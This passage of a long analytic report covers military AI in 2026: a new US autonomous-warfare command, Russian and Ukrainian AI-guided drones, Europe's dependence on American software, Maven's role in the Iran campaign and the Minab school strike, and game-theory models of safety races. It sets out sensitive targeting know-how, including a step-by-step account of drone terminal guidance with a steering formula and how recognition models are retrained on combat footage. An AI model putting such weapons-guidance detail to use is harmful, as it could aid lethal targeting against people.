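A major war would remove more of the barriers. Steckler expects political objections to fall first, then slow paperwork. Ukraine cut its approval time for new uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. One Ukrainian soldier told him that if a drone fails, "we simply stop using it". That works for cheap piloted drones, but not for expensive autonomous ones that might attack the wrong side. Haste has also killed people before. The United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production during the Second World War and lost more of them to engine trouble than to enemy fire. New factories and new doctrine would take years even in wartime, and Steckler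 worries that there will not be that much time in the next war.

He would keep some barriers. He would speed up testing by expanding it and keep people accountable for the use of force, even though their decisions take time.

The study is good evidence that the US military is moving more slowly than it planned, but weak evidence that the PLA is faster, because Steckler does not examine the PLA's progress against the same eight barriers. Chinese commanders also have to train crews, write doctrine and give up familiar weapons, and they have not fought a recent war in which they could learn which drones are useful. China's clearest advantage is on the industrial barrier, one of the slowest to overcome.

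### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters that would bring the Pentagon's scattered drone programmes together under one four-star officer. It would "fuse procurement with operations at scale", according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Normally the Army, Navy and other services buy equipment and train people, and separate combatant commands use them in war. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities" so that it could do some of both, as US Special Operations Command already does. Each service would set up a component of the new command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

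In June the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18–9 for a defence policy bill that would let the Pentagon create a full combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. A committee staffer said the command would have special powers over testing and limited powers to buy, Defense One (2026) reported. In April Hegseth had planned a smaller body within an existing command.

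Critics doubt that another headquarters will help. Common Dreams reported that Justin Logan of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that Hegseth had promised to cut the number of four-star officers by a fifth. A single command could fix problems like the Switchblade's two offices, and a proper career path for drone operators might weaken the old culture, but the command would do little about batteries and motors.

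Project Agincourt, a team led by Owen West and Max Strasiser, is preparing the command. Vincent obtained a one-page memo that the two leaders issued on 30 November (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). In it, they told the Pentagon to instruct the services on robotics careers by 4 December, confer with Congress on the command's powers by 31 December, and send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. The command should be able to do a basic version of its job (initial operational capability) by 1 October 2027.

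Congress has to legislate to establish a new combatant command and to give it special buying powers, and the Senate has to confirm its commander. The Pentagon expected the command's start-up funds to come from a reconciliation bill whose passage was already in doubt in October, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026). The bill's prospects have worsened since the Republicans lost both chambers in November. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth could use that to put existing drone programmes under one officer, but he cannot delegate powers he does not have or spend money Congress has not granted.

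## Russia, Ukraine and Europe: small budgets and wartime learning

Russia spends about a fifth as much on its armed forces as the United States, yet it has used thousands of partly self-guided drones in combat, many of them cheap. The European members of NATO together spend almost three times as much as Russia, but they have far less experience with such weapons and rely on the United States for important software.

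### Putin's prediction and Kronshtadt's swarm

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world", but Russian policy has been more modest. The national AI strategy, approved in 2019 and updated in 2024, names the United States and China as the leaders and concentrates on applying models built abroad, according to the CSIS study *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026). Russian developers adapt open-weight models such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek.

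The strategy aims to raise Russia's computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop by 2030. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. About 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips can provide that at the low precision AI models use, or perhaps 15,000 at the high precision scientific computing uses. Either way, the target is tiny compared with the computing capacity of the leading American laboratories.

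Some Russian companies promised much more. In 2021 the drone maker Kronshtadt presented Grom, an uncrewed combat aircraft that would command up to ten smaller drones and reassign their tasks in flight. Two years later the company took on a partner to write swarm software, which Bondar reads as a sign that its own attempt had failed. At an arms show in 2024 it displayed only a revised airframe. Its larger surveillance drone, Orion, does fly, but Ukrainian forces have repeatedly shot it down, and specialists who examined the wreckage found no computer suited to advanced AI. By August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. Kronshtadt is a poor measure of Russian capability, which its announcements overstated in 2021 and its troubles understated in 2025.

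### What Russia uses in combat

The drones that Russia did field came from companies with civilian customers, from volunteers and from makers about whom little is known.

| Drone | What the onboard software does | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lancet | Refines the aim during the final approach, after a person has picked the target | An operator's interview and the maker's statements |
| Molniya | Keeps homing on the chosen target if the radio link fails | Russian technical and press reports |
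| V2U | Searches for targets and selects one, with no radio link in recent versions | Ukrainian examination of captured drones |
| Experimental Molniya, 2026 | Picks an object of a type it has been trained to recognise, within an area that the operators chose | Ukrainian examination of wreckage |

The ordinary Molniya matters most because there are so many of them. Civilian engineers designed it in garages from foam and plywood, and the state paid for mass production once it had proved useful. Its software follows a moving shape that stands out from the background, but cannot distinguish a tank from a lorry. The first version reportedly cost about $300, and a reconnaissance version with better optics and a satellite link about $5,000. A Lancet costs around $50,000. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets. Even at $5,000 each, the Molniyas would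 have cost about $11 million in total, compared with about $20 million for the Lancets.

The V2U is more advanced. The ones Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-phone modems, but those intercepted in October and November had none, so nobody could have steered them. The drones reportedly run YOLOv5, a freely available program for detecting objects in images. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon. The missing modem is good evidence that the drone flies without an operator, but it is little help in judging how well the software chooses targets.

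The evidence for V2U swarms is weaker. Witnesses have seen six or seven of the drones flying in formation. Bondar suggests that they recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, but warns that this is an inference. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes the drone as coordinating "dozens".

On 6 July 2026 an experimental Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* investigation. Operators had sent the drone to the station, and its software apparently selected a propane tank as its target during the final approach. The drone failed to steer around a building and never reached the tank. Russia was evidently willing to use the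 system before it worked reliably.

Ukrainian specialists could examine the software on a Russian drone because the Russians had not encrypted its computer. They found pictures of the terrain and code listing the types of object the software could recognise, including petrol-station equipment, according to Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026). Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was its Jetson Orin, a civilian module that costs several hundred dollars, but the account of what the software did comes from the Ukrainian side.

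### American chips, mostly through China

Ukrainian military intelligence keeps a public database of parts from captured Russian weapons. Bondar found that 705 of these parts came from drones and could support AI. US-based companies made 57 per cent of the processors, 69 per cent of the memory and 38 per cent of the sensors. Chinese companies made less than 9 per cent of the total. Many of these parts also have ordinary uses, so the count is evidence of where Russia's electronics come from, but not of how many of its drones use AI.

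Other estimates give China a much larger role. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites an estimate that China supplies 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. Both figures can be roughly right, because Bondar counted parts by where their maker is headquartered. She counts a Californian company's chip as American even if it reaches Russia through a trader in Hong Kong, though China supplied it. She also calls China the main channel for such parts, and Ukrainian authorities say about 60 per cent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China.

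Sanctions have not stopped American parts from reaching Russian weapons. In August 2026 Ukraine reported finding a Jetson Orin in Russia's new S-71M cruise missile. Its markings dated it to March 2025, three years after the West tightened its export controls. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) said only that the part "may indicate" the use of AI. In October, *Ukraine finds US-made navigation sensor inside Russia's new jet-powered drone* (Katola, 2026) reported another American part, which improves the accuracy of the Geran-4's autonomous navigation.

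Nvidia says it doesn't sell these modules in Russia and cannot track each one after resale. Controls on large data-centre chips do little to keep Russia from getting a module that hobbyists and robot makers can buy. The American lead in chips therefore gives the West less of an advantage in small drones than in training frontier models.

### Rubicon

Russia has also reorganised its drone operators. In August 2024 its defence ministry founded the Rubicon Center, which develops and tests drones, trains instructors and sends its own units to the front. It grew from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to roughly 5,000 in spring 2026, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026).

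Russia's Rubicon units get drones directly from manufacturers and report problems back to them. The units mostly hunt Ukrainian drone crews and supply vehicles well behind the front line. Ukrainian brigades near Kostiantynivka attributed some Russian advances to Rubicon because they could no longer resupply their forward positions, but Rubicon has not produced a breakthrough.

Rapid growth has also weakened Rubicon. It has lowered its recruitment standards and taken crews from ordinary regiments, so part of its gain is a loss elsewhere in the army. Russia planned to expand its Unmanned Systems Forces from 87,000 people at the end of 2025 to 165,000 a year later, but was missing its monthly recruitment quotas. Little of this effort would appear in a count of AI spending, but it probably affects results as much as the software does.

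### How a Ukrainian drone flies the last kilometre

A drone often loses its radio link just before it strikes, because hills and buildings block the signal as it descends and the enemy puts jammers near valuable targets. An attack with guidance software goes roughly as follows.

1. The pilot flies towards the target by watching video from the drone. If satellite navigation is jammed on a long flight, software can find the drone's position by comparing roads and rivers below with stored satellite images, as Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) explains.
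2. At about a kilometre from the target, on average, the software can recognise military equipment in the video. The pilot chooses a target and locks on.
3. The software follows that part of the picture from frame to frame and measures how far it is from the centre.
4. The drone turns to bring the target back to the centre, and repeats the correction until impact.

The third step needs little computing. For a target close to the centre of the picture, the angle the drone must turn is approximately

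angle = field of view × (distance from the centre in pixels ÷ image width in pixels)

If the camera has a 60-degree field of view and an image 640 pixels wide, a target 64 pixels to the right of centre is about 6 degrees to the right. The drone does all of this processing on board, so jamming its link to the pilot no longer stops the attack, though it does prevent the pilot from calling it off.

This is much less than full autonomy, because a person has chosen the target. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard called it "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. The method fails when the software loses the target, for instance when soldiers move through woodland or a vehicle blends into its background.

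### Hit rates

The CSIS estimate that Steckler cited comes from an earlier study by Bondar, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025). Others have given different estimates.

| Source | Without AI | With AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, 2025 | 10–20% | 70–80% | A study based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers |
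| A Ukrainian official, 2024 | 30–50% | 80% | A prediction made to Reuters |
| Ukrainian developers, 2025 | Not given | 80% | The developers' own claim |

The official's figures, reported in Nover's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*, imply an improvement of 1.6 to 2.7 times. CSIS puts it at three to four times, which fits a starting point of 20 per cent, but from 10 per cent the improvement would be seven or eight times. None of these figures comes from a controlled trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the software. Some of the manufacturers interviewed sell such systems. CSIS adds that the drones aren't very precise and that Ukrainian forces expect them to hit within a "reasonable radius" of the target.

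In Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), a summary of a Forbes article, a drone operator disputed the developers' claim and said that a skilled pilot with good equipment could also reach 80 per cent. The disagreement may be mostly about jamming. Suppose a skilled pilot hits 80 per cent of the time while the link holds, but the link holds on only one flight in four. The pilot's overall rate is then 20 per cent. Software that did no better than the pilot, but kept working without the link, would raise the overall rate to 80 per cent. The software is therefore most valuable where jamming is heavy or pilots are inexperienced. In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), a pilot who had attacked what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away said that "we simply could not hit it" without the software.

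AI guidance was rare when CSIS did its research. In 2024 Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones, equal to about 0.5 per cent of that total. Use has since grown. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of the strikes used AI guidance. The Hornet, which can fly more than 200 kilometres, is American, and its maker, Perennial Autonomy, wrote the guidance software itself. The company began as a project founded by Eric Schmidt, who chaired the NSCAI.

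### Learning from combat

Ukraine keeps unusually good records of its drone strikes. According to the President of Ukraine, its drones struck nearly 820,000 targets in 2025, and the military recorded each strike. In *Defence Forces have struck more than 800,000 enemy targets with drones* (2026), the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, put the total for 2026 so far at more than 800,000 and credited drones with over 90 per cent of all hits. These are the government's own counts, and a "target" can be anything from one soldier to a missile launcher.

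Engineers use the recordings to improve the software. When Russian crews change their camouflage, engineers label the vehicles in new footage, retrain the model and install it on the next batch of drones. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets from their own operations, social media or the defence ministry's archive. Small models run on cheap chips and are quick to retrain.

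The software's range for recognising a target rose from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre, and to two in good conditions. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in 11 seconds and a kilometre in 36, so the pilot can hand control to the software earlier, before the link fails. Crews also need less training, between half an hour and a day for the automatic functions.

An improvement of this kind costs little because the drone doesn't change. Budgets are a poor measure of it, since a retrained model can raise the hit rate of thousands of drones without any new purchases. But the advantage may not last. CSIS reported that an enemy can copy drone hardware within weeks, and Ukraine encrypts its software to slow the Russians down. Russia gathers combat footage too. Not all of this experience would be useful elsewhere, because a model trained on Russian vehicles in Ukrainian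 fields would need new data to find ships near Taiwan.

### Europe's money and its American software

Europe has more money than Russia, but its real advantage is smaller than the gap in total spending, because prices are lower in Russia and NATO's 30 European governments buy much of their equipment separately.

There is no published total for European spending on military AI. Britain cannot separate its AI costs from those of wider programmes, but in its June 2025 defence review it promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors and weapons. France set up a defence AI agency in 2024 with about €300 million a year, roughly 0.5 per cent of its military spending. The European Defence Fund has about €7.3 billion for 2021 to 2027, but that covers every kind of military technology.

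In February 2026 a German parliamentary committee approved first orders worth roughly €540 million for attack drones from two young German companies, Helsing and Stark. Helsing had announced a year earlier that it would make 6,000 of its HX-2 drones for Ukraine. Europe can therefore develop its own AI-guided weapons, though orders do not guarantee deliveries. By comparison, Ukraine fired more than 6,000 Hornets in three months.

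NATO turned to the United States for command software. In April 2025 it announced that it had bought a version of the Maven Smart System, the targeting aid described earlier, from the American company Palantir. The purchase took six months and was, according to NATO, one of the fastest in its history. The alliance can evidently adopt AI quickly when a finished product exists.

Russia also depends on American technology, but a smuggled Jetson module keeps working without further American help. Command software needs updates and support, and intelligence loses its value within hours or days. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, which showed European governments how quickly such help can end. The EU's €150 billion defence loan scheme, agreed that May, generally limits parts from outside Europe and Ukraine to 35 per cent of a product's cost.

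Compared with Russia, Europe lacks combat experience and large stocks of cheap drones more than it lacks money or engineers. Ukraine can help Europe make up some of this shortfall. Litnarovych (2026) reports in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* that Ukraine has offered its targeting technology to Britain. If Europe has to fight without American help, its dependence on the United States is a more serious weakness than its lack of experience and drones, but it matters much less if the two fight together.

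### Whether smaller wars drive the great powers to race

Kempkey and colleagues reviewed existing research and historical cases to assess whether wars such as the one in Ukraine make a war between great powers more likely. Their category of "non-great-power conflict" includes civil wars, proxy wars and wars between a great power and a weaker state. They rated the likely direction of each effect but not its size.

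They divide the argument about military AI into two steps. The first is that these wars speed up its development and spread, and they consider the evidence for this strong. Development cycles in Ukraine have shrunk from years to months, and Ukraine's Avengers software flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week in drone video. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea exchange designs and battlefield lessons. Wartime designs have also spread to the United States, whose LUCAS drone is copied from Iran's Shahed.

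The second step is that faster development feeds an arms race between great powers, making war between them more likely. Kempkey and colleagues call this "real but contested in both direction and size". States that believe AI favours the attacker may want to strike first, and faster weapons leave less time to think in a crisis. Past arms races were most dangerous between established rivals, as the United States and China are.

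Cheap drones have inflicted heavy losses on armoured attacks in Ukraine, and weapons that favour the defender can make war less likely. Scharre has argued that "arms race" is the wrong term, because military AI spending falls well short of the abnormal growth that marks an arms race. Much of the investment might also have happened without the war in Ukraine. The Pentagon justified Replicator mainly by the size of China's forces, so the war may have influenced which drones it bought more than its decision to compete. Kempkey and colleagues expect competition in military AI to intensify, but consider any resulting rise in the risk of great-power war uncertain and "possibly modest".

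## AI in the 2026 war against Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran, which the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with help from the Maven Smart System, the decision-support software described earlier. On the first morning they hit a primary school that was on their target list. The PLA has no comparable combat experience, so the war is the best evidence yet that the United States is ahead of China in using AI like Maven, but it is weaker evidence of how American forces would do against China.

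### From a camera to a proposed strike

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources for its version of Maven in 2024 and has since added more, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The sources include drone video, radar, satellite images and intercepted signals. Computer-vision models search the pictures for possible targets, and the software draws a yellow box around each one. An analyst checks the label. If the object is worth attacking, the user selects it, and an algorithm ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could reach it by time, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

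Much of the time saved comes from connecting systems. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

Palantir, the company that builds Maven, added language models later through a separate layer of software. When the war began, the model in use was Anthropic's Claude, despite a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Analysts can ask it questions in ordinary language, use it to search documents and ask it for possible courses of action. A former Maven technology chief said that language models can also go through thousands of computer-vision detections and look for patterns over time.

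It is unclear how close Claude came to choosing targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps officers identify points of interest. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reported that Maven, partly powered by Claude, suggested targets before the war, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Both accounts could be right, because other parts of Maven may have produced the coordinates.

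People still had to approve each target. A former senior defence official told the Post that staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually of three-star rank, signs off. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said in March that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". This rule keeps a person responsible but doesn't specify how long that person must spend on a target or what they must check.

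### A thousand targets in a day

CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) gives a total of about 6,000 targets struck, and its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) gives more than 11,000. These totals and the first-day figure give a rough daily pace.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | More than 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
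| Days 2 to 13 | About 5,000 | About 420 |
| Days 14 to 29 | About 5,000 | About 310 |

Unofficial totals are higher. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 13,000 targets after a month, and a July commentary, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), gives 13,500 strikes. Some of the difference may come from counting strikes instead of targets. Israel, for example, had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets by 11 March.

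The pace fell by more than half after the first day, though the software presumably hadn't slowed down. Staff had prepared much of the opening target list in advance. The Israeli military said the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites, and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of possible targets that goes back years. The first-day total therefore reflects preparation and firepower as well as AI. The later pace better indicates what people and software could sustain, though it also depended on aircraft, weapons and the number of worthwhile targets left.

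CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but does not name the earlier campaign it is using for comparison. It also cites an anonymous official who said that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models made it another five times faster. Together, those gains would make the targeting process 50 times faster, but nothing in the Iran campaign's totals suggests that American forces could attack 50 times as many targets as before.

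The best-known staffing figure comes from an exercise in 2023 and 2024, in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the output of the main US cell for urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps needed about 20 people, while the Iraq cell had more than 2,000. But nobody was shooting at the corps or trying to deceive its sensors, and it did not have to keep up the work for months. In the Iran war, the Pentagon was sending in more analysts to vet targets, according to the Post, so the software had not removed the need for people.

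Officials and Palantir have said little that outsiders can check. According to DefenseScoop, Cooper said AI cut work that took hours or days to seconds, but he did not identify the systems. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, according to Al-Monitor (2026). However, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose weapons. According to the July commentary, Maven supported almost all the strikes, but "supported" could mean anything from finding a target to showing it on a map.

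### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, including 123 children. Early Iranian reports put the toll as high as 175, and in April a local prosecutor revised the official figure to 156.

The school building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. By 2016 a fence or wall separated it from the base, and it had its own entrances. Satellite images also showed a sports field and brightly painted walls.

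Within two weeks, a preliminary military inquiry had found that the United States was responsible for the strike on the school, according to The New York Times. CENTCOM officers had set the coordinates using out-of-date information from the DIA, which still labelled the school as a military target. In 2019 an analyst had recorded that the site's status had changed, but in a system that did not connect to the main intelligence database, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The Decoder describes a similar account in the *Los Angeles Times*.

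CNN's sources described a more deliberate failure, in which senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. They did so for "expediency", according to Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Bloomberg's sources said that Hegseth had cut CENTCOM's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site.

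### Whether AI contributed

Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officers and others who agreed. A former senior defence official told the Post they would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. By September, however, officials involved in the inquiry were telling Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. The title of Erfan's summary overstates this, since the Pentagon has not published any finding that AI was to blame.

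These accounts differ partly in what they count as a failure of AI. No public evidence shows that a model examined a picture of the school and mistook it for a military building. Bloomberg's sources complained instead that staff used Maven to do in minutes the checking that had once taken hours. Some CENTCOM personnel expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company later added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags errors that people have missed. This suggests that the earlier version lacked a useful check, but not that the check would have saved the school.

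CNN's sources, by contrast, said the warnings did appear. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) places them in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. Perhaps the older databases showed a warning that did not appear in Maven. Which account is right matters because better software could fix a missing warning, but not a hurried commander's failure to heed one.

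Armies made this kind of mistake long before they had AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA, using old maps, identified it as a Yugoslav arms agency. But striking faster produces more mistakes even if the error rate stays the same. If one target in 1,000 is wrongly identified, a force that goes from striking 100 targets a day to 1,000 goes from one error every ten days to one every day. If it also checks each target less carefully, the error rate rises too. MyJoyOnline quotes Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, as warning that this emphasis on speed leaves "very little time for meaningful verification".

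*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after Maven was introduced there, though the rise alone does not prove that Maven caused it. Better software could in principle reduce harm by spotting civilians that people overlook.

There is still no official explanation of what caused the Minab strike. An officer from outside CENTCOM submitted findings in April, but CENTCOM had not released them as of July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). As of early July, the Pentagon had not asked the DIA for the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One US official told CNN that the independent inquiry replaced that review, but other sources said both could have gone ahead. In October, the Pentagon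 planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). O'Connor wrote more than three weeks after the vote that the report was still unpublished.

Air Force Times reported that more than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether the military used Maven to identify the school as a target. The public still doesn't know whether it did, or who approved the strike.

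### Running out of targets and missiles

By July Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the target list was "mostly exhausted". Yet according to O'Connor, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region in late November, as well as the few oil tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". His criticism applies more to American strategy than to Maven, which by most accounts did what its users asked. But it also means that a count of targets is limited evidence of military strength.

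Faster targeting also uses up munitions sooner. Striking 300 targets a day requires 9,000 weapons a month at one per target, and often more. The United States was also using Patriot and THAAD interceptors, which shoot down incoming missiles. The war used so many munitions that officials were hoping in December for about $45 billion to rebuild the stocks, and Senate appropriators had already put missiles first in their draft bill.

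Money will not refill missile stocks quickly. In a June report quoted by The Cipher Brief, GAO criticised a purchasing system that rewards "starting fast", awards large contracts early and too often measures success by money spent instead of weapons delivered. The United States can evidently speed up targeting much more easily than missile production.

### What would carry over to a war with China

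The gain that would carry over best to other wars is practice. American staff have used Maven for months under real pressure, found some of its faults and prompted at least one important change to the software. China cannot get that experience by studying the war from outside. European forces share only part of the benefit because, although NATO has bought a version of Maven, most of the people who used it in this war were American or Israeli.

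American forces made more than 11,000 combat flights in the first 29 days of the campaign, a pace that would be much harder to repeat against China. China has far stronger air defences than Iran, and it could jam communications, attack satellites and strike the bases where the staff and computers are. Maven's usefulness depends on the data it receives. A commander who has lost half of its data feeds may be worse off than one who never depended on them, at least until the staff relearn how to work without them.

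A war over Taiwan would also involve more moving targets, such as ships and mobile missile launchers. A list prepared years earlier is little help in finding them, so software that searches new images quickly would be more valuable than it was for fixed sites in Iran. China would have more ways to hide or fake those targets than Iran did, and the Iran campaign provides little public evidence of how well Maven can find hidden targets or recognize fake ones.

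The error at Minab could happen again in a war with China, where the target list would be longer and the pressure to act fast greater. But the DIA has given China higher priority than Iran's navy, according to The New York Times, so the agency's files on Chinese bases may be more up to date.

The shortage of munitions would carry over most directly to a war with China. American forces would depend more on long-range missiles against defences that aircraft cannot safely approach, and these missiles are expensive and slow to replace. China would be fighting close to its own factories. If the United States ran short of missiles after a few weeks, it would gain little from software that could propose more targets.

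## How belief in a gap can lower safety: race models and the missile gap

A government that believes it is behind may field weapons sooner and test them less, even if that belief is wrong. Game theorists have worked out when cutting safety would be rational. In one well-documented case, the United States feared between 1957 and 1961 that it trailed the Soviet Union in missiles, and acted on that fear although the gap did not exist.

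### A race that careful teams can lose

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI. They thought the model would also suit other technologies in which finishing first brings a large advantage. It has four rules:

- Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
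- The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so every unit of safety costs a unit of speed.
- The winner avoids a disaster with probability *s*. A disaster harms every team equally.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The letter *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

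Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level just below *s* − *D*. The follower compares two options:

- If it overtakes, it succeeds with a probability of about *s* − *D*, and that is also the value of this option.
- If it holds back, the leader wins and succeeds with probability *s*. This is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower.

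The follower is indifferent when *s* − *D* = *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* = *D*/*e*. The leader chooses this level of safety because the follower would overtake a more careful leader, and a less careful leader would take extra risk without any benefit. If *D*/*e* is more than 1, the leader chooses complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for any number of teams, with *D* as the gap between the best two.

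At maximum enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4 and accepts a 60 per cent chance of disaster. A leader that is only 0.1 ahead accepts a 90 per cent chance. These percentages depend on an arbitrary scale, so they show the direction of the effect and are not forecasts.

The teams in the paper never misjudge the gap, but the model is easy to extend to teams that do. A leader that is really 0.4 ahead but believes it is 0.1 ahead would accept the 90 per cent risk. It would gain nothing from the extra 30 percentage points of risk, because it would have won anyway. Believing it is behind is worse still. The next table shows this for a leader that is 0.4 ahead, with enmity of 0.5.

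| What the leader believes | Safety it chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| It is ahead by 0.4 (correct) | 0.8 | 20% |
| It is ahead by 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| It is behind by 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% |

Both sides can make this mistake at once, and many Chinese military writers do think that China is behind. Moderate overconfidence can be dangerous too. If *e* = 1 and a leader that is 0.4 ahead believes it is 0.6 ahead, it will choose a safety level of 0.6. A follower that sees this can win with a level just under 0.2, and the chance of disaster is then about 80 per cent, compared with 60 per cent under an accurate estimate. A much larger overestimate would reduce the risk. A leader that believed it was 1.0 ahead would choose complete safety, the follower could win with a level just under 0.6, and the chance of disaster would be about 40 per cent.

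### When knowing a rival's strength helps

Armstrong and colleagues also compared races in which the teams know different amounts. They drew each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
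|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. Even two strong teams will cut safety if all capabilities are public and theirs are close. Public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low, as in the second row.

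Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The exception is a race in which skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner among many teams is then unlikely to be weak.

In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, the chance that state 1 beats state 2 is

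P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−m(k<sub>1</sub> − k<sub>2</sub>)</sup>)

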